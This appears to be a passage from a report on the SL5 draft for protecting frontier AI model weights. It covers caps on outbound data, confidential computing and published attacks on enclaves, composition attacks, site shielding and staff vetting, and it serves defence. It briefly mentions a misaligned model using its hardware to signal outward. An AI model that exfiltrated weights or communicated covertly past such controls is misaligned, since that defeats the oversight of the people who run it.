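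But internal use could catch up. With 100,000 agents, the same calculation gives 80 Mbit/s, at which theft would take 28 hours. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, which is the kind that would run this many agents. Greenblatt argued in 2024 that a company's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, and called this ratio the main uncertainty in the proposal. The 10,000 agents would pass one trillion tokens in 23 days. His estimate now looks too low for a model that does research around the clock, although much of that model's output never needs to leave the enclave.

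### Smaller weights, smaller outputs

Both attackers and defenders can benefit from compressing data. An attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could probably compress the weights to about one bit per parameter, because the thief can retrain the model afterwards to repair some of the damage. A trillion-parameter model would then take up 125 gigabytes instead of a terabyte, and would fit through the 8 Mbit/s channel in about 35 hours. A company that calculates its cap from the size of its own files will therefore overestimate how long a theft would take, here by a factor of eight.

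To make outputs smaller, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the long intermediate notes that reasoning models write before they answer. These notes should stay in storage inside the enclave, since investigators may need them if a model misbehaves. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest combining results inside the enclave, sending out only the information that someone needs, or having the covered model send out a short experiment plan for a weaker model outside to carry out. The last option saves the most bandwidth on long coding tasks, but the result depends on how well the weaker model follows the plan.

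The text that leaves can also be compressed more tightly than with ordinary tools. If both sides of the boundary have the same small language model, the sender can use its next-token predictions to encode likely tokens in only a few bits. The receiver runs the same predictions to recover the exact text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) improved this method in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* by tuning the small model to different subjects. On real chatbot conversations, this shrank text to about 9% of its original size, compared with 18% without the tuning. If a token is about four characters of ordinary text, 9% is roughly three bits per token.

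The table shows these measures applied to the 10,000 agents. The assumption that nine-tenths of their tokens are intermediate reasoning is plausible but not measured.

| What leaves the enclave | Rate needed | Time to steal 1 terabyte | Time to steal 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, at 16 bits | 8 Mbit/s | 11.6 days | 1.4 days |
| One token in ten, at 16 bits | 0.8 Mbit/s | 116 days | 14 days |
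| One token in ten, at 3 bits | 0.15 Mbit/s | 617 days | 77 days |

The bottom row happens to match RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, which is about 0.15 Mbit/s if spread evenly. The two limits are not interchangeable, because RAND applied its limit at the outer edge of the network and Thiergart and colleagues put theirs at the edge of the enclave. But the match suggests that a limit on this scale could support a large group of agents if the company is disciplined about what it sends out.

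Rinberg and colleagues also tested more drastic compression. They asked the model to rewrite its answer briefly, then compressed the result, which reduced the answer to about 3% of its original size. This could work for a summary but is risky for code, where a small change can break a program.

In their most extreme method, a small model attempts a problem, asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, and then revises its attempt. Each answer takes one bit. On the easier benchmarks, the revised attempts solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved at first. On the harder ones, they solved 7% to 38%. The 72% comes from a set of 12 problems, and the small model reached 67% on the same set when it answered its own questions. Most of that gain therefore came from the extra thinking rather than the stronger model's answers. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production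 use.

Some research output is much bulkier than text. In Llama 3.1 405B, the internal state for one token at one layer is 16,384 numbers, or about 262,000 bits at 16 bits each. A 1 Mbit/s link could carry fewer than four such states a second, so interpretability researchers have to process this data inside the enclave and send out summaries. Images and video pose a similar problem, and Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting them to certain groups of machines under closer oversight.

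Since the draft sets no bandwidth threshold, each company has to set its own cap based on the model's size and the expected attacker, so that stealing the model would take too long to be practical. Limiting the rate is not enough, because almost four terabytes can leave in a year at 1 Mbit/s, and the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop may work for years. A company should therefore also track the total data that has left since it created a model, and investigate when that total approaches the size of a compressed copy. The draft mentions bandwidth accounting as an additional measure, but it seems essential against attackers this patient.

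### Insights and keys fit through any cap

Limiting the outbound data rate can't protect algorithmic insights, because they take up too little data. A description of a new training method might take up four kilobytes, about two pages of text, and would leave in about three hundredths of a second at 1 Mbit/s. To delay it by 90 days, the company would have to cut the rate to one bit every four minutes, which would make the model unusable.

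The cap also does not protect most insights, because researchers write, discuss and test their ideas on the wider SL5 Network, outside the Weight Enclaves. The air gap, the rules about who may see what, and checks on material that leaves the building have to protect this information.

Encryption keys are even smaller, and the cap delays a 256-bit key by less than a thousandth of a second. This matters when the company moves weights on encrypted drives, because the terabyte of weights on a drive has already bypassed the cap and only the key still protects it.

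### Training across several sites

The cap is most disruptive for a company that wants to spread one training run over several sites. Each site trains on different data, and the sites regularly have to exchange and combine model updates, each about as large as the model. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, one update is two terabytes, which takes about 18.5 days to send at 10 Mbit/s.

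Raising the cap would defeat its purpose. To send two terabytes a day, a site would need a link of about 185 Mbit/s, and at that speed a thief could copy the one-terabyte model in 12 hours. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed the cap. As a speculative example, they suggest reinforcement learning across several sites, with staff carrying updates between them once a day. Two terabytes fits on a single drive, but each site would have to train for a day without updates from the others.

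Researchers have developed training methods that need less frequent contact between sites. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine their changes and continue from a shared version. According to Scher and Thiergart's review, this worked about as well as ordinary training for a model with 150 million parameters when the sites exchanged changes every 500 steps. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, results were slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps between exchanges and worse still at 500.

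These results offer little support for pretraining with daily exchanges. At the Llama pace of 6.2 seconds a step, a day contains about 14,000 steps, 28 times the longest interval in those tests. The models tested were also tiny by frontier standards. Reinforcement learning is a better candidate because the model may have to finish long tasks before each update. If a step took ten minutes, a day would contain 144 steps. But the DiLoCo tests used ordinary language model training, so we can only guess whether their results apply to reinforcement learning.

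Missed deliveries could be a problem too. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) explains that DiLoCo relies on successful exchanges to remove the differences that build up between copies, and that ignoring failed exchanges risks destabilizing training. The paper proposes a looser exchange that keeps the differences small but doesn't eliminate them. A company that depends on couriers would want something similar, since a snowstorm or a drive that fails inspection could otherwise spoil a training run.

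Compressing the updates might avoid the need for couriers. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that shrank updates 117-fold without harming performance, but only in fine-tuning. A hundredfold reduction would turn two terabytes into 20 gigabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to send at 10 Mbit/s. The draft requires physical media only above the cap, so an update this small could apparently travel over the SL5 Network. However, the long-distance links it would travel over may not be secure, and an eavesdropper with an old copy of the model could use the updates to bring it up to date.

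Two enclaves could also split the work unevenly. One could make all the updates to the model's weights, and staff could carry the new weights to the other each day. The second enclave would only attempt tasks and send back the text of its attempts. At 16 bits per token, a 10 Mbit/s link carries 625,000 tokens a second, which is a useful amount. However, the attempts would come from a model up to a day old, and reinforcement learning generally works better with attempts from a more recent model.

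Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that if long-distance links cannot be secured, the need for physical media could severely restrict or rule out training across sites, and they ask for creative alternatives. Until someone demonstrates such an alternative at frontier scale, a company that wants SL5 protection should plan for a single site with enough power and accelerators for its largest training run.

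## Choosing hardware that can hold decrypted weights

A company can encrypt weights on every disk and cable, but an accelerator has to compute with the decrypted values. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a frontier model, which uses billions of weights to produce each token. So while a model trains or runs, its weights are unencrypted somewhere in the data centre, and the choice of hardware determines which other components can read them.

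In an ordinary server, quite a few components can hold decrypted weights. Accelerators plug into a host, a conventional computer that runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators. The host loads the weights into its own memory, then copies them to the accelerators. An attacker who takes over the host therefore gets all the weights, and only has to get them past the cap on outgoing data and the air gap.

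Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by having the hardware protect data during processing, even from whoever runs the host. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected region inside a processor (unlike a Weight Enclave, which is a set of machines). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) surveyed leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among areas of AI security work. Most current efforts cover only inference, although training exposes the same weights.

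### The path of a prompt

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, describe a complete protected path, which they built by changing the firmware of an existing Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910A. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the same order of events. A prompt to a protected model would travel as follows:

1. **Attestation.** When the accelerator starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and records a cryptographic fingerprint of it. It combines this fingerprint with a secret built into the chip to derive keys, and uses them to agree on a session key with the sender. The sender can then tell that it is dealing with a genuine chip running approved firmware.
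2. **Encrypted arrival.** The sender encrypts the prompt in a way that also exposes any alteration. The host copies the encrypted prompt into the accelerator's memory without having the key. The weights arrived in the same way when the model was loaded.
3. **Locking.** The accelerator cuts off the host's access to the memory that holds the prompt, the weights and the working space.
4. **Decryption and computation.** The accelerator decrypts the data in place and runs the model.
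5. **Re-encryption.** The accelerator encrypts the answer and only then lets the host read that piece of memory. It overwrites the old prompt with zeros, while the weights stay locked until someone unloads the model.

If the chip decrypted the weights before locking the memory, the host would have a brief chance to copy them. In Ascend-CC, decryption starts only after the memory manager confirms the lock. If the host interrupts, the confirmation never arrives and the weights stay encrypted.

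A company also has to decide where to decrypt the model's answers. The draft calls for monitoring of what leaves a Weight Enclave, and a monitor cannot inspect an answer that only a researcher's terminal can decrypt. The simplest solution is probably to decrypt answers on a small, tightly controlled machine at the enclave's boundary. That machine would become an attractive target, but it would hold only answers and never the weights.

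### What the SL5 draft requires and what Nvidia sells

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation and continued it in Blackwell. The table compares these chips with the draft's requirements for accelerators in a Weight Enclave. The assessment of the gaps comes mainly from Thiergart and colleagues.

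| Feature | Requirement in the SL5 draft | Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | The chip has an identity key from manufacture, keeps its keys where the host cannot read them, and can attest to its identity and firmware | Largely present |
| Signed firmware | The chip rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker fully controls the host | Present |
| Signed workloads | The chip checks a signature on every program before running it | Relies on an enclave in the host's processor |
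| Memory isolation | The accelerator decides which memory the host can reach, and the host cannot override it | Relies on an enclave in the host's processor |
| Encrypted links | Chips authenticate each other and encrypt everything they exchange | Blackwell encrypts links between GPUs in a server; fast direct transfers to other servers do not work in this mode |
| Tamper protection | Covers the computing cores and memory as well as the key store, and may erase secrets on detecting an attack | Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks |
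| Protection against combined operations | Approved programs cannot leak data when the host runs them in an unexpected order | Absent |

Reliance on the host's processor is the most serious of these gaps. Nvidia's design extends an enclave in an Intel or AMD processor to include the GPU. A whole virtual machine on the host, including its operating system and Nvidia's driver, has to be trustworthy. If an attacker breaks the processor's enclave, the GPU's protections may not help, because the GPU takes its instructions from the virtual machine that the attacker now controls. By contrast, Ascend-CC treats the entire host as hostile and trusts only the accelerator.

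Outsiders also find Nvidia's system hard to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of the system, found that Nvidia had layered new protections over older components to keep existing software working. Data can move between the processor and GPU by several routes, each with its own format. According to the study, this complexity gives attackers more openings and makes the security guarantees harder to reason about.

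Signed firmware stops an attacker from loading altered code, but the company has to trust the manufacturer's signing keys and everyone who can use them. Firmware implements all the other protections, so a state that obtained a signing key could switch them off. The draft proposes assessing suppliers and testing samples of the hardware, but these checks could easily miss a change a state had made carefully.

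A company considering a later generation of chips, from Nvidia or another vendor, should ask whether the accelerator can enforce memory isolation by itself. A vendor may advertise confidential computing for a whole rack but still depend on the host's processor to enforce that isolation.

### How much speed it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with confidential computing on and off. The tests ran on a single server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel processors, with Intel's TDX enclave technology on the host. The inference figures below are losses in throughput, and the training figures are increases in the time per step.

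| Workload | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 1 | 35–39% |
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Inference on MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same, across more GPUs | 8 | About 3% |
| The same, with 256-token answers | 8 | 14% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
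| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |

The MiniMax tests used 1,024-token prompts and 32 simultaneous requests. A mixture-of-experts model, such as MiniMax-M2.7, uses only some of its weights for each token.

The arithmetic hardly slows down. Part of the overall slowdown comes from encrypting the host's commands to the GPU, which adds at least 12 microseconds to each command. Software can remove most of this delay by grouping commands. The rest of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which software cannot avoid. Training involves a lot of this traffic, so it slows down more than inference does. A 13% slowdown would add about 12 days to a 90-day training run.

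The performance loss is probably greater than these numbers for frontier training, which runs across many servers. Normally a network card can copy data directly into a GPU's memory, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to go through the host's memory over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers. An emerging standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but it needs hardware and drivers that their system did not yet have.

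Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of GPU programs because the measurements could reveal protected data. Engineers rely on this profiling to tune training code. They could do much of the tuning on unprotected machines with a dummy model, as long as performance there is similar enough.

Ascend-CC added even less overhead in its inference tests. With 2,000-token inputs, it slowed a 125-million-parameter model by 0.91% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.028%. But these are small models on an older chip, so the tests provide little evidence about the overhead of encrypting traffic between many accelerators.

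Speed is no longer a good reason to leave confidential computing off during inference. The case is less clear for training because no one has published measurements from a large cluster.

### Attacks on processor enclaves

The benchmarks assumed that the enclaves were secure. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly showed that they were not.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes an October 2025 attack that used a device attached to a server's memory to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With these keys, an attacker could forge proof that any machine was running a genuine Intel enclave. The attack also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. The equipment used second-hand parts and cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. According to *New Attacks Against Secure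 Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. Two other attacks from that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory.

The attack defeated attestation for Nvidia's GPUs without compromising the GPUs themselves. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation from someone else's GPU as their own, then ran AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's checks. A company that relied on this attestation could send its weights to an unprotected machine.

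In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a second device, a small, low-cost board that someone can install in minutes. The board makes a protected virtual machine keep running on old data as though it were current. It affects both Intel and AMD systems, and on Intel systems it also lets an attacker forge attestations.

These attacks exploit compromises that the vendors made for speed and capacity. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and they cannot detect whether the data are up to date. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), an older Intel design for personal computers resisted attacks like TEE.fail, but Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. The paper concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

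Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks are outside their threat model. SC Media reported that neither planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, and Intel indicated that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors. This position is consistent with the design of their products. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that the design is meant to protect against the hosting company's software but relies on that company not to attack the silicon.

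That assumption is more reasonable in a Weight Enclave than in many other places, because the company owns the machines and guards control who gets near them. An attacker would need a few minutes at an open server and control of its operating system, probably with help from a technician. This is much harder than the $1,000 price suggests, but it is well within reach of an attacker with a billion dollars and experience recruiting insiders. A company that aims for SL5 therefore has to defend against physical attacks itself.

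Guards cannot stop attacks that use only software, because an attacker can break into a host over the network without entering the building. *Mior* (2026) demonstrated one such attack against AMD's enclaves, in which a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) could read and change protected memory or forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another, which extracted the root secret behind attestation on the first generation of AMD chips with enclaves. These attacks are the better argument for accelerators that do not depend on the host's processor.

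Accelerators have physical weaknesses too. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, November 2026) reports changing the fuses, which are settings a manufacturer burns permanently into the silicon, in a cut-down version of Nvidia's A100 chip. The change turned an 8-gigabyte cryptocurrency mining card into what was effectively an 80-gigabyte A100. The A100 is older than Nvidia's confidential computing, so the result did not break it, and Kate did not report extracting any keys. But the SL5 draft gives keys stored in fuses as an example of an unforgeable identity, so a buyer should ask for evidence that newer chips resist this kind of interference.

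Attestation has a weakness even when no keys are stolen, because it shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none of them stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine.

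An isolated site can defend fairly simply against forged and diverted attestations. The company knows every machine it has installed, so it can list their individual identities and send keys only to those machines. Chuang and colleagues mention such a list as a mitigation. An impostor machine would also need a cable connection inside the Weight Enclave. The list does not help if the attacker has compromised a machine on it, so the company still needs to inspect its servers.

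### Approved operations that leak in combination

Suppose the company has approved two small programs for its accelerators. One copies data within the accelerator's memory, and the other encrypts a finished answer and passes it to the host for delivery. Normal work requires both. The host chooses the order in which they run and the memory addresses they use, so an attacker who controls the host could have the first program copy a slice of the weights into the space for the answer and the second send it out. Both programs have valid signatures, but together they leak part of the model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

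The host has many chances to do this. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a simple imitation of a language model needed about 181 separate commands for each step of generating text.

Dhar and colleagues address this problem by attesting the sequence of tasks as well as the individual programs. The model's owner computes a cryptographic code over the programs in their correct order, and the user does the same for the addresses where the host has placed them. After locking its memory and before decrypting the weights, the accelerator recomputes both codes from the contents of its queue. If the host has added a task, changed the order or pointed to a different program, the codes do not match and the accelerator stops. Under a further rule, the host can copy out only memory that holds encrypted output.

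This works best when the company knows the whole sequence in advance, as with inference on a finished model. Researchers developing a model change their code all the time, and every change would need a new approved sequence. The check also doesn't show whether the approved sequence is safe, so if a reviewer overlooks a leak in a training program, the program will still pass.

The other proposal is to run only verified fused kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, and fusing combines several kernels into one. Engineers already do this for speed, but it also stops the host from controlling the steps inside the combined program, so the host has fewer ways to rearrange them. The company then has to show that each fused kernel writes only permitted outputs, and that no combination of the remaining kernels can leak data.

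Fused kernels do not require a new chip or the vendor's help, so they suit a company that wants to start now. However, the company's own engineers have to write and verify large programs that are harder to change. The approach is poorly suited to interpretability research, because a verifier would have to distinguish a legitimate summary of the model's internal states from disguised weights.

Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both approaches as an open question for all the main uses of weights, including training. Inference is the sensible place to begin because its operations are repetitive and it will run most of the AI agents that do research. For training, the company will probably have to trust the host more than the draft recommends. The cap on outgoing data applies in either case, so a successful composition attack would leak the weights slowly.

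### A module that only runs the model

Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical alternative, a proposed device called the secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside a single tamper-resistant case. The device would accept prompts and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

A processor enclave protects part of a general-purpose machine, and even the best enclaves depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if compromised. A dedicated hardware module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would hold the weights in write-once storage, with fixed pathways to the area that handles inputs and outputs. An independent monitor would watch for invalid operations. Because this design would be much simpler, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that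 it has certain security properties, which is likely impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

Companies already use hardware security modules to protect cryptographic keys in roughly this way. However, those contain fairly simple circuits, while a weight module would need something close to a full GPU, along with its power and cooling. Existing tamper-resistance standards were not written to address attacks by the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that adequate tamper resistance would take 18 months to four years to develop. They expect the complete module to be several years from production, and suggest keeping its performance loss below 10%.

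An attacker could still distill the model from its answers, however well the hardware's case protected the weights. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key module can safely offer, but nobody has done the equivalent work for AI inference.

The bigger limitation for a development environment is that a write-once module cannot train the model or let researchers examine its internals. It could protect a finished model that writes code and designs experiments for the company. But the company would still need ordinary accelerators in a Weight Enclave for training, so a copy of the weights would exist there at least until training ended. The module would reduce the number of machines with readable weights, perhaps by a lot if most of the company's computing goes to inference.

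### Why the company has to ask for features years ahead

Chip designers have to include features like memory isolation before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A customer who asks for them afterwards has to wait for another generation of chips. The SL5 draft therefore tells companies to approach vendors while the architecture can still change, and to write the security features into purchase contracts as functional requirements.

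In *Part II* of a report on hardware for verifying how developers use their chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly estimated that adding such changes to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. According to some of their sources, major architectural changes take three years from design to rollout. A vendor that started at the end of 2026 would deliver between late 2027 and late 2030, or in late 2029 if the work took three years. That leaves little or no slack before the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

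Petrie and Aarne add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A single company does not have to wait for the whole industry, because it needs only enough new accelerators for its largest training run and its internal use of the model. But it will also own many older chips, and it will be tempted to use them in the Weight Enclave instead of keeping them for less sensitive work.

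Retrofits could help sooner. Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures that fit around existing accelerators and show signs of tampering, or permanently disable the chip when someone tries to open them. An attacker may find an added part easier to separate from the chip than a built-in one. An enclosure also doesn't stop the host from controlling the accelerator's memory if the accelerator allows it. Firmware updates are quicker still, and Ascend-CC shows that they can achieve a lot on a suitable chip, but only the manufacturer can sign them.

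Until better chips arrive, a company can turn on confidential computing in its current chips, use retrofitted enclosures where they are available, and allow as little software as possible on the hosts. The security of its weights will then depend heavily on who can physically reach the servers.

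## Building the site and vetting the people

US intelligence agencies already keep their most sensitive material in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), which are designed to keep foreign states out. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs how the agencies build and run them. Thiergart and colleagues base their physical security requirements on this directive, with some changes for private companies. The requirements protect covered models and secrets instead of classified information, and the company does its own vetting instead of using government clearances. The company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the finished facility, whereas a government official approves a SCIF.

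### Red Zones

Red Zones hold every machine on the SL5 Network, including office terminals. Black Zones are areas with no network path to protected information. The two can be in the same building, so a company could put ordinary internet-connected computers across the corridor from a Red Zone, as long as the networks stay completely separate. Fences, guarded lobbies and other controlled areas around the Red Zone give guards a chance to notice an intruder early.

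The table lists the main measures. Thiergart and colleagues say that builders should include radio shielding in the design from the start, as far as is practical. The other entries in the last column are judgements.

| Measure | What it defends against | Adding it to a finished data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling that form one barrier without gaps | Break-ins, including through ducts and ceiling spaces | Hard, because every pipe, duct and cable crosses the barrier |
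| No windows, or sealed and shielded ones where safety codes require them | Reading screens from outside | Easy in a server hall, harder in an office |
| Soundproofing | Listening through the walls | Moderate |
| Entry vestibules | Following someone in, sharing badges | Fairly easy if there is space at the doors |
| Alarms on entry points and motion sensors inside | Break-ins | Easy, if guards are close enough |
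| No wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Bugs, hijacked phones, accidental connections | Moderate, because staff must find every built-in radio |
| Radio shielding and power conditioning for the whole zone | Leaked signals | Very hard |
| Shielded racks for systems that process covered models | Leaked signals, including between parts of the site | Hard, but possible one row at a time |

An entry vestibule, or mantrap, is a small space between two interlocking doors. Each person must prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors check that nobody else has entered with them. The device ban affects daily work more than the vestibule does. It covers video conferencing, so researchers in a San Francisco Red Zone could not hold a video call with technicians at the data centre, even over the SL5 Network.

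Guards have to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock sensitive material in approved containers when they leave, and within five minutes if the material stays in the open. A running cluster can't be locked in a container, so the five-minute limit presumably applies to a data centre. Even five minutes may be too long, since the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes once an attacker controls the server's operating system. The alarm therefore has to go off when an intruder reaches the outer wall, and the wall has to delay them.

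TEMPEST is the US government's term for dealing with leaked signals. Electronic equipment emits faint radio waves and its power draw varies as it works, and someone nearby with the right equipment can sometimes recover data from these signals. The draft requires shielding around each Red Zone to block the radio waves, and dedicated power equipment to hide the variations in power draw. Racks in Weight Enclaves that process covered models also need their own shielding, which must reduce signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, letting through at most one ten-billionth of their power.

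TEMPEST mainly protects keys and other small secrets, since a terabyte of weights would take far too long to leak through a slow side channel. It also makes it harder for a misaligned model to use its hardware to signal to the outside. These are fairly narrow benefits for an expensive measure, especially as the openings in each shielded rack for power, cooling and network cables must also keep signals in. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, and whether a Weight Enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks.

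A company that fears only the theft of weights and keys could probably skip most soundproofing, because terabytes of data are too much to read aloud. If it also wants to protect algorithmic insights, it needs soundproofing wherever researchers talk about their work, which is usually in the offices rather than the server halls.

The continuous barrier and the radio shielding are the main reasons to design an SL5 site from the start. A company that leases an ordinary data centre and hopes to upgrade it later is taking a big risk. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states, and proposes that the US government study which existing sites it could retrofit. The SL5 team is prototyping mock data centres with frontier AI companies, according to the research programme MATS.

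### Checking the hardware

An attacker can also get into a Red Zone by tampering with something the company has ordered. If someone altered a chip at the factory, the company's own staff would carry it past the guards, and the attacker could then bypass all the zone's other protections.

The draft follows NIST's supply chain guidance. The company starts with an inventory of its suppliers, what each one provides, and how much harm a compromised product could do. It continually assesses those suppliers, including who owns them and how well they check their own suppliers. Its contracts require suppliers to pass the security terms on to subcontractors, and it also checks fourth- and fifth-party suppliers itself. It assigns sensitivity levels to outside developers with access to critical components, as it does to its own staff.

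The inventory should include routine equipment such as cooling controllers, because a saboteur could use it to shut down a cluster without touching an accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share.

Staff inspect critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These checks can reveal a relabelled old chip or an extra component on a circuit board, but they are much less likely to reveal a small malicious change among a chip's billions of transistors. Lists of approved manufacturers and sellers help keep out counterfeits, but a state could tamper with genuine products from an approved manufacturer.

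Testing a sample of accelerators before accepting them is a good way to find a defect present in every chip, such as memory isolation that fails to keep the host out, but it is likely to miss a few altered units. Suppose an attacker has tampered with 10 accelerators in a delivery of 100,000. If the company tests 1,000 at random, it has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the 10. For a 95% chance, it would have to test about 26,000, and the tests would still have to detect the tampering.

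The draft recommends buying from several suppliers where the market allows, because this makes it harder to compromise everything at once. The market mostly doesn't allow this for accelerators, since few companies make chips good enough for frontier training. A company can develop its own version of a critical component if the risk from buying it is unacceptable, but this is realistic only for simpler parts. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said there was no time to move the supply chain to the US, so other controls would have to compensate.

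Nevo proposes that the US Commerce Department trace AI components from factory to data centre, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with them, and that the government consider a list of trusted suppliers. The US already has a Trusted Foundry programme for making sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only when working for the government.

### Five sensitivity levels

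The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is for jobs with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the model weights. The company reviews the levels every year and whenever a job changes significantly.

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview the employee and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

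Staff have more obligations at higher access levels. Those at the two lowest levels sign a non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. At SenL-3, they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 also requires notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds special procedures for custodians and restrictions after they leave the company.

Monitoring also increases, from occasional criminal record checks and account audits at the lowest level to close monitoring of how SenL-5 staff use the most restricted systems. Information security, legal, human resources and physical security staff share information, and the company can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. Human resources records can be useful because, according to NIST's guidance, there is compelling evidence that ongoing resentment or conflict with colleagues often precedes some kinds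 of insider crime. However, using the records this way raises privacy concerns.

Two-person rules are meant to limit what an untrustworthy employee can do after passing all these checks. They require two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, which takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time staff before accounting for holidays and sick leave.

Dual authorisation applies the same idea to commands. The company lists its most sensitive operations, such as copying weights to a drive, and the system carries them out only after two people approve. For operations on weights, at least one approver has to be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce dual approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. It can also use an approval step in ordinary software, but this is probably weaker because an attacker who controls the software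 could forge the second approval.

Suppose each operation needs two approvers from a pool of 20 custodians, and a foreign state has a 1% chance of recruiting each custodian. The state has about an 18% chance of recruiting at least one, but less than a 2% chance of recruiting two or more. If the system picks each pair at random, two recruits would have a 1 in 190 chance of being paired for any given operation. In practice the risks are not independent, since a state could use its first recruit to find the second. The two-person rule also fails if busy staff approve whatever their colleagues ask for.

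The draft has a more basic problem with SenL-5, its highest level. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and all terminals on the SL5 Network are in Red Zones. A researcher who never accesses the weights would therefore need either that level or a SenL-5 escort all day. With several hundred researchers, the company would have to give SenL-5 to so many people that the level would lose much of its value.

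A better rule would reserve SenL-5 for server rooms and Weight Enclaves, and let people at a lower level work unescorted in Red Zone offices. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a working copy of a later version, seems to move in this direction by tying the vetting requirement to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves.

### How AI companies hire

Even with that change, a company would have to vet much of its research staff to some degree, and many researchers are not US citizens. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart said that an "extremely high proportion" of technical staff at AI companies are non-citizens, perhaps in positions where nobody could replace them. The talk's only figure was that perhaps 70% of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were East Asian. Thiergart called such numbers informal, and this one doesn't measure citizenship.

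Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. This figure overstates the share of non-citizens, because it includes naturalised Americans and Americans who studied abroad. Another survey found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had done their undergraduate degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Companies do not publish their own figures, so the share of staff that a citizenship requirement would exclude is unknown, but it is probably large enough that the requirement would badly damage many research teams.

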